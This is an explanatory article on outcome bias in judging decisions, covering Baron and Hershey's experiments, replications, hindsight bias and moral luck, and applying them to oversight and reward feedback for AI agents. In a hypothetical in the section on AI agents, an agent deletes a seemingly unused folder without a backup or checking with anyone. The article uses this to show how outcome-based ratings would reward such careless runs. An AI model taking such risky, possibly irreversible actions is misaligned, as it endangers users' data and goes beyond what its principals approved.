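# Outcome bias in judging completed decisions, and its effect on feedback to AI agents

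## What does it mean to judge a decision by its outcome?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better because it turned out well, or worse because it turned out badly, when the result adds no information about how good the choice was. Psychologists study it mainly by giving people short written cases that differ only in their endings.

In one such case, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked students to consider a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Chest pain had forced him to give up work he enjoyed. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In two otherwise identical versions of the case, the man either has a successful operation or dies from it. Although the students were reminded to rate the thinking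 behind the physician's decision, on average they rated the decision higher when the man lived.

When the physician made the decision, the man could expect about ten more years without surgery, in pain. With surgery, he had an 8% chance of dying from the operation and a 92% chance of living about fifteen more years without the pain, if the life expectancy of survivors is 70. Counting only years, surgery gave him an expected 13.8 (0.92 × 15), against 10 without it. A man who badly wanted to see the next few months might still sensibly refuse, and Baron and Hershey picked the 8% after a pilot study so that the choice would look difficult. But however one weighs pain, work and risk, the calculation has the same inputs in both versions of the case. The man's death doesn't change the 8%, and it reveals nothing about how much he valued his remaining years.

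Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decision maker knew, or could have known, when choosing. The outcome is what happened afterwards, including anything due to chance. A physician who never looked up the death rate made a bad decision even if the patient does well, because the physician could have found that figure.

People often call a decision bad when they mean only that it ended badly. Baron and Hershey worried that their participants might interpret the question that way, which is one reason they asked about the quality of thinking. They also asked some participants afterwards whether the outcome should count. Most said no, but they had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

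### Who knew what

Rating a decision differently after learning its outcome does not by itself show bias. Suppose a hospital board learns only that a surgeon operated and the patient died. The surgeon had examined the patient beforehand. Perhaps he looked too frail for surgery and she operated anyway. His death makes that a little more likely, so the board has a weak reason to think worse of her decision.

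Baron and Hershey address this by sorting information according to who holds it, using "judge" for anyone who evaluates the decision. Actor information is what the decision maker knew at the time but the judge doesn't know, such as the surgeon's impression of the patient. Judge information is what only the judge knows when judging, such as the outcome. Joint information is what both of them know, such as the 8%. An outcome is legitimate evidence about the quality of a single decision only when it helps the judge infer actor information. For example, a judge who doesn't know what odds the decision maker faced may reasonably guess that they were worse if things went wrong.

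A test for bias therefore has to remove actor information by telling the judge everything relevant that the decision maker knew. The judge must also know the outcome. If the ratings still change with the outcome, no reasonable inference about hidden knowledge can explain the change.

Most earlier experiments do not meet this condition, and Baron and Hershey discuss several of them. Walster found in 1966 that people held a driver more "responsible" for an accident when the damage was greater, but responsibility can mean how much punishment someone deserves, and it may make sense to punish more for worse consequences. Mitchell and Kalb in 1981 had nurses read about a colleague who left a bed railing down, after which the patient either fell out of bed or came to no harm. The fall affected the nurses' judgments, but they might also have learned something from it about the patient that the nurse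 on duty could have seen, such as whether she was alert or slept fitfully. Zakay reported in 1984 that managers counted good results among their criteria for judging other managers' decisions, which was sensible wherever the other managers knew things their evaluators didn't.

Baron and Hershey took care to rule out actor information. Participants in a pilot study had cited surgical skill as a reason to let the outcome count, so in one experiment they specified that the physician who makes the decision never performs the operation and has no say over which staff member does. In another, they replaced medicine with money gambles and told participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled every chance event, since nobody can have inside knowledge of a fair wheel.

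The two concede that participants may not believe they know everything the physician knew. They reply that a judge is still biased if he has no good reason to doubt what he has read but doubts it because of the outcome. That seems right as a matter of definition, although it leaves open exactly how such a person reaches his judgment.

### Two routes from the outcome to the rating

Even with all the facts on the table, knowing the outcome can change a rating in two ways, which Baron and Hershey set out in a small diagram. In words it comes to this:

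- outcome → judged probability of that outcome → rating of the decision
- outcome → rating of the decision

The upper route runs through hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more probable or foreseeable once one knows that it occurred. Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. Someone who hears that the bypass patient died may come to feel that the operation was always riskier than 8%, and that alone can distort their judgment of the decision. If only expected years of life count, the operation stops being worthwhile once the risk of death passes one in three, because (1 − 1/3) × 15 = 10. A judge who came to believe the risk was 40% would conclude, with correct arithmetic, that the physician had chosen badly.

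The lower route doesn't involve any change in the judge's estimate of the probability. The judge still believes the risk was exactly 8%, but thinks less of the decision anyway. Baron and Hershey were looking for this direct effect, which is what "outcome bias" means in the strict sense.

A little notation (not theirs) keeps the two apart. Write the rating as R(p, o), where p is the risk that the judge believes the physician faced and o is the outcome. Suppose a judge who learns of a success believes the risk was p₁, and a judge who learns of a death believes it was p₂. The gap between their ratings is then

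R(p₁, success) − R(p₂, death) = [R(p₁, success) − R(p₂, success)] + [R(p₂, success) − R(p₂, death)].

The first bracket is the contribution of hindsight, and the second is outcome bias. If an experimenter can get both judges to accept 8%, then p₁ = p₂, the first bracket is zero, and any remaining gap between their judgments is outcome bias. This is why the bypass case includes the probabilities. Outside the laboratory, nobody fixes p, and the two effects can add up.

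Researchers measure outcome bias by comparing ratings of the same decision with a good and a bad ending. In a within-subjects design each participant sees all versions of a case, while in a between-subjects design each sees only one. The within-subjects design makes small effects easier to detect because each person's ratings are compared with their own. But people remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which shrinks the effect, and seeing two cases that differ only in their endings may suggest to them that the ending is supposed to matter. Baron and Hershey used within-subjects designs in four of their experiments, including the one with the bypass case, and a between-subjects design in the fifth to address the second problem.

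Studies use different rating scales, so researchers often convert the gap into an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread. If the same decisions average 6 on a ten-point scale when they end well and 5 when they end badly, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.5.

### An old complaint

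The distinction between the quality of a decision and its outcome dates back to at least the fifth century BC, when Herodotus wrote his *Histories* (Herodotus, 1920, English translation). In it, the Persian Artabanus warns King Xerxes, who is planning to invade Greece, that a good plan defeated by chance "was no less good", and that a bad planner who succeeds by chance has only been lucky.

In *Logic or the Art of Thinking*, first published in 1662 and known as the Port-Royal Logic, the French theologians Arnauld and Nicole (1996) call judging decisions by events "a weakness and an injustice, often condemned but rarely avoided". When somebody fails, they observe, others always find some imprudence that explains the failure, much as astrologers who already know what happened can always find the arrangement of stars that caused it. At the end of the book, they say people should instead consider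 the size of a good or harm together with its probability. Their example is people who are terrified of thunder, although lightning kills, by their reckoning, at most one person in two million.

By the twentieth century, the idea that a decision should not be judged by its outcome was widely accepted in decision analysis, the discipline of laying out options, probabilities and values before choosing. Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, wrote in 1984 that every real decision is a bet, and that its quality depends on the stakes and the odds. He called this a very familiar elementary point. Ronald Howard, a pioneer of the field, told Stanford Engineering that nobody can judge a decision by the quality of its outcome. Baron and Hershey wanted to know how well people outside the profession followed this rule.

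### From physicians to AI agents

The same question now comes up about AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions. It runs a command, receives the response, and produces the next command based on it, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The full record of a run (the steps, the responses and the final result) is called a trajectory. The overseer is the person or system whose ratings are used to approve, correct, select or train the agent. Because people can read only so many trajectories, the overseer is often an LLM judge, a large language model that rates them in a person's place.

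Feedback here means ratings of an AI system's behaviour, or comparisons between two behaviours, that developers use to train or select the system. In one common procedure, the agent attempts a task twice and an overseer marks the better attempt. Developers collect many such comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them and express its prediction as a score. The agent then makes new attempts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts becomes more frequent. People need not look at most of these new attempts, so any habit the overseers had when making their comparisons can carry over into the score and from there into the agent.

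Overseers can give process feedback, which rates how the agent did the work, step by step, or outcome feedback, which rates the final result. They can also judge ex ante, before they know the outcome, or ex post, after they know it. These two distinctions are easy to confuse. An overseer who reviews a trajectory step by step, already knowing how it ended, is giving process feedback ex post. The students who read about the bypass operation were in the same position.

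Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a full disk. The agent finds a large folder that looks like leftovers from an old project and deletes it without making a backup or checking whether anyone still uses it. The disk has room again, and nobody misses the folder. The overseer sees a finished job and gives the run a high rating.

If the agent had taken the same steps but the folder had held the only copy of last year's invoices, the overseer would surely have rated the run very low. Yet the agent would have seen the same file listing and taken the same gamble, so the two runs deserve the same rating for decision quality. If 19 out of 20 such folders are junk, an overseer who judges by results will approve the deletion 19 times and condemn it once. A more careful agent that first copies the folder somewhere safe frees the same disk space in those 19 cases but takes longer. An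 overseer who judges only by results therefore has no reason to prefer the careful run in any of them, and has a reason to prefer the careless one if speed counts.

The step from the physician to the agent is an analogy, and it is imperfect in at least two respects. One is that overseers are often better placed than Baron and Hershey's hospital judges would be in real life. A trajectory contains the very responses that the agent received, so much of what would be actor information in a surgeon's case is joint information here, and the overseer has less excuse for leaning on the result. (Some of it stays hidden: whatever the underlying model picked up in its earlier training does not appear in the record of a run.)

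The other difference is that the worry here is mostly about good luck. Baron and Hershey had in mind malpractice suits and elections, where decision makers may suffer for their bad luck. The deleted folder is a case of good luck, which is harder to notice because nobody has a reason to ask about the missing backup after a run that ends well.

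## What did the original experiments find, and have they been replicated?

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments, and in all five, people judged a decision, or the person who made it, more favorably when the outcome was good. Another team repeated part of the work 35 years later, mainly because most of the original groups were small.

### Medical decisions

In Experiment 1, 20 University of Pennsylvania undergraduates, recruited through a sign on a campus walkway and paid by the hour, rated 15 medical decisions. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) through 0 (both options equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Some cases were variations on the bypass operation, with a liver patient in place of the heart patient, or with the patient making the choice instead of the physician. The rest concerned diagnostic tests. Fourteen of the cases formed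 seven pairs, and the two cases in each pair differed only in outcome.

On average, the students rated the successful version 0.70 points higher. They rated the physician's bypass decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across the surgery cases, the gap was 0.80 when a physician decided and 0.48 when the patient did. The patient cases are useful because a reader might suspect that a physician knew something the description leaves out, but has much less reason to suspect this of a patient.

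The widest gaps came from a problem in which the two options were exactly equal. A patient has disease A or disease B, with equal probability, and the physician must pick one of two tests. Test 1 correctly identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B. Test 2 identifies 86% and 98%. Treatment for A always works, and treatment for B works one time in three. The chance of a cure is therefore

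Test 1: ½ × (0.92 × 1 + 0.80 × ⅓) ≈ 0.593

Test 2: ½ × (0.86 × 1 + 0.98 × ⅓) ≈ 0.593

In one case, a physician chose Test 1, which pointed to disease A. Students rated the choice of test −0.07 on average when the operation that followed worked and −1.30 when it failed. In a pair of cases about a worthless test for a foot infection, the ratings were 1.15 after a cure and 1.20 without one, so there was no gap in the expected direction.

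In nearly half of the pairs, a student gave both versions the same rating, and many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey counted pairs in the same way in Experiments 2 to 4:

| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Higher after the good ending | Higher after the bad ending | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | 44.3% | 9.3% | 46.4% |
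| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions | 49.1% | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| 3 | 40 | Taking the riskier gamble | 60.0% | 11.9% | 28.1% |
| 3 | 40 | Declining the riskier gamble | 46.5% | 13.2% | 40.3% |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions | 31.0% | 12.6% | 56.3% |
| 4 | 25 | The physician's future competence | 26.7% | 11.3% | 62.0% |

(For the decisions in Experiment 4 the paper gives 43.7% as the share of equal ratings. That appears to be the sum of the two unequal shares, so the table has the remainder.)

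Experiment 2 used the surgery cases again, with 41 students and a finer rating scale, from −30 to 30. Ratings averaged about 5 points higher for the successful version when the physician made the decision and about 4 points higher when the patient did.

Baron and Hershey also added a screening problem. A woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of women without one. After a positive result, the probability of cancer would be

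(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

which is still below 20%. The X-ray has costs and risks and can't give them a reason to treat, so the physician should skip it. The students thought the opposite. They rated doing the X-ray 16.8 when the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 when she turned out to have cancer, and they rated skipping it −1.0 and −9.3. The outcome changed their ratings here too, but they also had the two decisions in the wrong order whatever the outcome, so their idea of a good decision was some way from a decision analyst's.

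After each rating, the students scored the arguments for and against the decision from 0 (irrelevant) to 30 (decisive). One argument for surgery was that it might succeed, which would be better than living ten more years without it. One against was that it might kill the patient. Both are about what might happen, so each is just as good an argument whether the operation succeeded or failed. But when a physician had decided, students gave relatively more weight to the arguments in favour if the operation had succeeded. Baron and Hershey found no reliable shift of this kind when the patient had decided or in the X-ray cases, although the ratings of the decisions still differed. They say they cannot explain the discrepancy. A change in how people weigh the arguments can therefore explain at most part of the effect.

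### Gambles and roads not taken

Experiment 3 used money gambles. In one problem, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and he will learn how the gamble came out whichever he picks. On the scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across four such problems, the gap averaged 9.9 points, about twice the gap in the surgery cases.

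If the man takes the $200, he has $200 however the gamble would have come out. But students rated that choice 9.3 when they read that he would have won $300, and 15.1 when they read that he would have won nothing. Across the problems, the forgone outcome moved ratings by 5.0 points, half as much as an outcome the man actually received. So someone who sensibly turns down a gamble can get less credit when judges learn that it would have paid off. Baron and Hershey could not have tested this with surgery, because people usually don't find out how an operation that didn't take place would have gone.

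### People who said the outcome should not count

The last eight students in Experiment 1 were also asked whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still, as a group, rated the successful decisions higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, yet they had rated the successful decisions higher by 0.43, 0.29, 1.43 and 0.71. The average of these four gaps is about 0.7, no smaller than the average for all 20 students.

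In Experiment 4, Baron and Hershey had students rate physicians' decisions and predict each physician's future competence from 0 to 100, imagining that prospective patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. At the end, they asked them all to write down whether the outcome should count. Of 33 students, 29 said it shouldn't count when rating the decision, and Baron and Hershey analysed only those 29. For the competence predictions, they kept the 25 who also clearly said the outcome shouldn't count there.

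Even so, students rated the decision 2.9 points higher on the 60-point scale when the outcome was better, and the physician's competence 3.4 points higher. These gaps are small, and the one for decisions is clearly smaller than in Experiment 2, perhaps because the researchers had removed the people who approved of using outcomes, or because the instructions were stricter about what the physician knew and controlled. Students with a larger gap for decisions also tended to have a larger gap for competence (r = 0.85). Many of the 29 said afterwards that outcomes probably had influenced them, and that they hadn't thought about the role of outcomes until they saw the questions at the end.

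### Letting someone else choose

For Experiment 5, the between-subjects one, Baron gave a questionnaire to 111 students in his own course on thinking and decision making.

The students imagined that a classmate would make two choices between gambles, with both of them winning $20 or both winning nothing each time. The student could then make the next two choices or leave them to the classmate. Eight yes-or-no questions measured how willing students were to let the classmate choose, from accepting $5 to do so to paying $5 to do so. Students answered the questions before they knew anything about the classmate's choices and again after reading how the first two had gone.

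Each choice was between an ordinary deck of cards, half red and half black, and a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. A red card won. The classmate drew once from each deck, in one order or the other, and won both times or lost both times.

When the mystery deck came first, switching to the ordinary deck was a better decision for a classmate who had lost than for one who had won, because the first card was evidence about the mix of cards in the mystery deck. If every mix is equally likely to begin with, drawing one red card raises the chance that the next card is red from 1/2 to 2/3, and drawing one black card lowers it to 1/3. A winner who switches therefore gives up a 2/3 chance of winning for a 1/2 chance, while a loser who switches improves the chance from 1/3 to 1/2.

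The result still affected some students' willingness to let the classmate decide. Of the 29 who read about a winner in this version, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about a loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. When the ordinary deck came first, 5 students became more willing and none became less willing after a win, while 2 became more willing and 8 became less willing after a loss. The other 67 students, a majority, did not change their answers. Many of those who explained their answers said that it was all luck, or criticised the classmate for touching an unknown deck, and only one student who showed the bias gave the result as a reason.

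### The 2023 replication

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) returned to the bypass case with 692 people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. One reason was that twenty students are too few to show how large an effect is. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. Each participant read one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient decided and the operation either succeeded or failed. Before rating the decision on the original scale, participants had to answer four questions correctly, including what percentage of people die from the operation and whether this one succeeded.

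People rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure, which still leaned slightly towards thinking it correct. The effect size d was 1.10 when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. People also disagreed more after a failure, when the standard deviation was 1.47, than after a success, when it was 0.81.

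Some of the difference between ratings of the physician's and the patient's decisions may come from a separate objection, that the choice belonged to the patient. When asked to explain their ratings, 48 people raised ethical concerns, mostly this one. The objection applies equally whether or not the operation works, but 29 people raised it after the physician's decision ended in failure and 16 after it ended in success.

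The gap for the physician's decision was 1.36 scale points, compared with 0.90 for the same case in 1988. For the patient's decision, it was 0.86, compared with 0.25. These differences are not good evidence that the bias has grown, because the within-subjects design of 1988 probably shrank the gap. Aiyer and colleagues also mention their comprehension questions as a possible cause. The questions reminded people of the result just before they rated the decision, and might have suggested that the result was important.

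Effect sizes are even harder to compare than scale points, because researchers calculate d in more than one way. For the 1988 bypass case, Aiyer and colleagues divide the gap by the spread of the ratings and get 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient. For all the 1988 cases together they give 0.90, which they calculate from the test statistic (4.04 / √20). This is equivalent to dividing the gap by the spread of the gaps from one person to the next, which is often narrower than the spread of the ratings. The d of 1.69 in *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, in which 46 people judged parents' decisions, is calculated the same way (11.47 / √46 ≈ 1.69). Comparing it with the 1.10 therefore doesn't show that parents are judged more harshly than physicians.

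### Is it a bias if people stand by it?

Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether one should consider the outcome when evaluating the decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The four groups' averages ranged from 4.13 to 4.49, and only 44 of the 705 people who finished the survey answered 1 or 2. In 1988, by contrast, first 7 of 8 students and then 29 of 33 had said that outcomes shouldn't count.

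Differences in design and wording may explain the reversal. The 1988 students had just rated the same cases with both endings, and when only the ending differs, it is easy to see that it can't affect the quality of the choice. The online participants saw a single story. Baron and Hershey had also reminded their students to rate the thinking behind the decision, whereas the question that Aiyer and colleagues report asks people to "evaluate the physician's decision", which in everyday speech can include how it turned out. Some of the 692 may therefore have answered a different question from the one the researchers intended. Nobody has tested any of these explanations.

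Calling people's ratings biased can mean two things. It can mean that the outcome sways their ratings when it shouldn't. This can be true even if they think outcomes should count, just as a gambler who thinks a roulette number is "due" is mistaken however sincerely he believes it. It can also mean that people break their own rule. Most of the 2023 participants didn't, since they said outcomes matter and then used them. Anyone who still calls them biased has to show that they are wrong to count the outcome in this case.

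The 44 people who said outcomes shouldn't count still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), a d of 0.64. (One sentence in the paper's discussion mistakenly describes them as the people who think outcomes are important.) The group is small, so the estimate is imprecise. Without the exclusions, the gap in the supplemental materials to *Outcomes affect evaluations of decision quality* is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 1.50, so it could be close to nothing or larger than the gap in the whole sample. The evidence that outcomes sway people against their stated principles comes from about 80 people, including the students from 1988.

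It also isn't clear how much weight to give what the other 94% said. Only 116 of the 705 mentioned the outcome when they explained their rating in their own words. People who had read about a success rated outcomes as more important than those who had read about a failure did (4.44 against 4.20), so even people's answers to this general question depended a little on the outcome they had read about. Perhaps many of them had no settled view before the survey.

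### Other tests

The online replication atlas run by FORRT, a network that promotes open and reproducible research, lists only one replication of Baron and Hershey, by Aiyer and colleagues. There seems to be no meta-analysis of outcome bias. But the bypass case has been used in at least one more large study. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) put it to 2,058 people in the United States as one item in a battery of 500 questions, meant to provide data for language models that imitate survey respondents. Again each person saw one ending. In this version, the operation that succeeded had a death rate of 8%, and the one that failed had a death rate of 2%. Calculated as in the original case, surgery gave the patient who lived an expected 13.8 years and the patient who died 14.7, so the physician whose patient died had made the better decision.

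The successful decision still averaged 1.66 and the failed one 0.88. Toubia and colleagues gave the same people the same version again about four weeks later, and the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. Both gaps are smaller than the 1.36 that Aiyer and colleagues found for the physician, as one would expect if some participants noticed that the failed operation had been safer.

Researchers also tested for outcome bias outside medicine early on. Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, gave Israel Defense Forces officers four versions of a military case. The person in the case either obeyed orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation called for, and either succeeded or failed. The officers thought that successful decisions were more justified and came from better decision making. In *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome*, people judged a dam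 manager who held back water when rain might be coming. The researchers varied the chance of rain, so that holding the water was either right or wrong on expected value, and separately varied whether heavy rain fell. They report strong outcome bias.

Teovanović and colleagues had participants rate ten decisions, then rate them again a week later with different outcomes, to make it harder for people to repeat their earlier answers. The review *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes the measure as reliable but the week's wait as inconvenient.

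These experiments all used stories about strangers, and nobody's pay or licence depended on the ratings. Aiyer and colleagues tested only one story and warn against generalising from it.

### Does success raise ratings, or does failure lower them?

A gap between two endings has two possible sources. In the notation of the previous section, with p for the risk that the judge believes the physician faced,

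R(p, success) − R(p, death) = [R(p, success) − R(p, no outcome)] + [R(p, no outcome) − R(p, death)].

The gap in ratings between good and bad outcomes can combine credit for good luck with blame for bad luck. To separate the two, researchers need a third group that rates the decision without learning how it ended. Neither the original Experiments 1 to 4 nor the replication had such a group, as Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge.

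Whether the gap in ratings between good and bad outcomes comes from blame for bad luck or credit for good luck affects how overseers rate an agent that deletes an unfamiliar folder without a backup and does no harm. If the gap were all blame, they would rate the deletion as they would without knowing the outcome, and would err only in the rare cases that end in disaster. If a good part of the gap is credit, they overrate careless runs most of the time.

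Experiment 5 comes closest to having a baseline among the 1988 studies, because students said how willing they were to let a classmate decide before they learned the classmate's picks or the results. After two wins, 18 of 56 students became more willing and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 20 of 55 became less willing and 5 became more willing. Students seem to have given credit for wins and blame for losses about equally. But they learned which decks the classmate had picked at the same time as the results, so some of the change could be a reaction to the picks.

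In *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, Lipshitz and Barak (1995) had Israeli officers evaluate six versions of two military cases. Negative outcomes affected the evaluations more than positive ones did.

In one study from *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, a conference poster by Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues (2018), 79 participants read that Canada had passed a strict gun control law, after which gun deaths fell, rose or stayed the same. The outcome had a very large effect on how they rated the decision, but the poster doesn't give the average rating for each group. Even with those averages, "stayed the same" would be a doubtful neutral baseline, because a law meant to reduce deaths has arguably failed if deaths don't fall.

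## Why do outcomes change people's judgments of decisions?

There are at least five possible explanations. The most familiar is hindsight bias, in which the judge comes to believe that the outcome was always likely. The outcome may also make some arguments more vivid, so that the risks of surgery weigh more heavily after a patient dies. Judges may apply the rule that bad results signal bad decisions, which usually works, to a case where it doesn't. They may treat luck as a personal trait, so that a lucky decision maker seems a better one. Finally, the result may change their idea of what most people would have done, and they mark down anyone who seems to have done something else.

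### Hindsight

Much of the research on hindsight bias goes back to a 1975 experiment described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of the original paper). Students at two Israeli universities read 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about. One account described fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group learned nothing about the ending. Four other groups each read an extra sentence giving a different ending as the true one, so three of those groups read something false. All the students then estimated from the passage how probable each ending had been.

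Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The odds were about 2.6 times as high in the second group, at 1.34 (57.2/42.8) compared with 0.51 (33.8/66.2). In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people who were told an ending gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds roughly doubled on average, and they rose most for the endings that had seemed least likely.

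In two further experiments, students who knew the outcome overestimated how much they would have known without it, and how much other people had actually known. People who don't notice that their estimate has changed have no reason to correct it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes this failure to notice as the core of the bias.

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies, 83 of them published, and found a mean of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). Effects were larger for almanac questions, which ask for general facts, than for real events and case histories. People who judge decisions usually see something like a case history, so the mean effect for them may be a little below 0.39.

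Direct replications of the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* page lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants (d = 0.60), and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Both failures come from studies that also looked at symptoms of depression. Given the 95 earlier studies, the failures are a reason to doubt that Fischhoff's particular stories always produce the bias, but only a weak reason to doubt that the bias exists.

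In the bypass case, typical hindsight would make the choice seem closer than it was, but a judge who counted only expected years of life would still approve of it. Surgery would offer fewer expected years than no surgery only if the risk of death were above one in three. If learning of the death doubled the odds, the 8% risk would seem to have been about 15%. Even the largest of Fischhoff's 24 ratios, 3.5, would raise it only to about 23%. The shift in the bypass case should also be smaller than in Fischhoff's study, because his students weren't given a probability.

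### From "it was likely" to "she should have known"

To find out how much an outcome changes people's verdicts by changing how likely they think it was, researchers need to measure both the judged probability and the verdict. The best evidence comes from research on moral luck. In the standard example, two people drive home drunk. One kills a child who stumbles into the road, and the other gets home without incident. Philosophers, following Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams, have often assumed that people blame the unlucky driver more but also think nobody deserves blame for what they couldn't control. The puzzle of moral luck is that these two beliefs conflict.

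In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) describe a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. In one version of the story he drowns, and in the other she finds him standing where she left him. In one experiment, 566 people in the United States each read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, either how wrong she was to leave him or how much punishment she deserved. Wrongness ratings averaged 6.00 when he drowned and 5.17 when he didn't (d = 0.52). Punishment ratings averaged 4.60 and 3.15 (d = 0.76).

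The participants then estimated the probability of an accident. Those who had read about the drowning said 59% on average, and the others said 47%. The first group also agreed more strongly that the mother should have believed an accident was likely, which is roughly what lawyers mean by negligence. But the two groups hardly differed on whether she had actually known or believed it. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental States*, a review of research on moral judgment, describe a "backwards inference" from an outcome to what was in somebody's mind, but there was little sign of it in this story.

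Kneer and Machery then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the gap between two groups disappears after adjusting for their answers to an intermediate question. The outcome raised the judged probability, which raised judgments of negligence, which in turn raised wrongness and punishment. In a second story, about a toymaker who uses paint without testing it for lead, the outcome had no reliable effect on wrongness or blame after this adjustment, but a good part of its effect on punishment remained. Nobes et al. (2023) also found that the outcome affected blame and wrongness mainly through perceived negligence, and affected punishment directly as well.

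A mediation analysis can't establish which judgment people made first. Kneer and Machery's participants gave their moral verdict before they estimated the probability, so some may have raised the probability to fit that verdict. A more convincing test is to fix the probability and see what happens to the verdict.

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She believes it won't flood this year and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour causes a flood that kills a worker and his two children. In the first experiment, 169 people read one ending each. Those who read about the flood judged it more probable (d = 0.66), blamed the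 farmer more (d = 0.70) and wanted more punishment (d = 1.18). In a later experiment with another 169 people, the text added that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. Judged probability then barely depended on the ending (d = 0.10), and the effect fell to 0.38 for blame and 0.63 for punishment.

About half of each effect therefore remained. In a second story, about a man who speeds through a crossing to test his car, roughly three quarters remained. The effect on blame fell from 0.52 to 0.40, and the effect on punishment fell from 1.45 to 1.12. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the distortion of blame is ultimately rooted in hindsight bias. That seems too strong, because their figures suggest that hindsight accounts for between a quarter and a half of the effect. Those fractions are rough because each compares separate groups of people, but the reductions were statistically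 reliable when the researchers pooled the two stories.

The bypass case also suggests that hindsight isn't the only cause. People in the 2023 replication had to state the death rate correctly before they rated the decision, and the outcome still affected their ratings strongly. But people can repeat a figure without believing it. In the flood experiment, more than half of the participants put the chance of a flood above the expert's 5%.

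### Attention to what the outcome made vivid

Fischhoff also asked his students how relevant each sentence of the passage was to the result. One sentence was about British officers in the Gurkha war, who "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, its relevance averaged 5.78 among students who read that the British had won, 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 among those who read no ending. Students given the same facts judged their relevance differently depending on the ending they read.

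The effect of attention is hard to separate from hindsight. Someone trying to explain a British victory looks for facts that would lead to one and, having found them, thinks the victory was likely. Attention may simply be how hindsight works. If it were a separate cause, we would expect people to give more weight to the arguments that the result favours, even when the probability is fixed. Baron and Hershey found this shift only in cases where a physician had decided on surgery, so the evidence for attention as a separate cause is thin.

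### A rule that usually works

In ordinary life, bad results often come from bad decisions, and people rarely know everything the decision maker knew, so outcomes are useful evidence about decisions. People who have relied on that evidence for years may keep using it when a researcher has removed the reason for it. If so, outcome bias should persist when the probability of each outcome is held fixed, and it does. It should also persist when the outcome clearly gives the judge no information about the decision maker.

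In *To Punish or to Leave*, Martin and Cushman (2015) used a game that meets the second condition. One student, the roller, divided $4 with another, the responder, by choosing one of two dice. The selfish die had a two-thirds chance of giving the roller everything and a one-third chance of an even split, and the fair die had the opposite chances. The responder learned which die the roller had picked and how it landed. The choice of die already shows what the roller was trying to do, so the result of the roll adds no information about intent. Responders said in advance how they would react to each combination of die and result.

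Thirty-one responders could add up to $2 to the roller's money or subtract up to $2. Of these, 14 reacted to the choice of die and 14 to the result, and the choice and the result affected the amounts about equally. Another 31 responders could instead keep the same roller for a second round or switch to a new one. Of these, 24 reacted to the choice of die and only 8 to the result.

This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the explanation. If people took a bad roll as a sign of a bad roller, they should have avoided rollers who had bad rolls. They took money away for bad rolls, but most didn't hold those rolls against the person when choosing a partner. Liddell and Kruschke (2014), in *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions*, found much the same in a game where players paid into a common pool and the computer randomly raised or lowered their payments.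 Participants fined other players mostly based on how much reached the pool, and excluded them mostly based on how much they had meant to pay.

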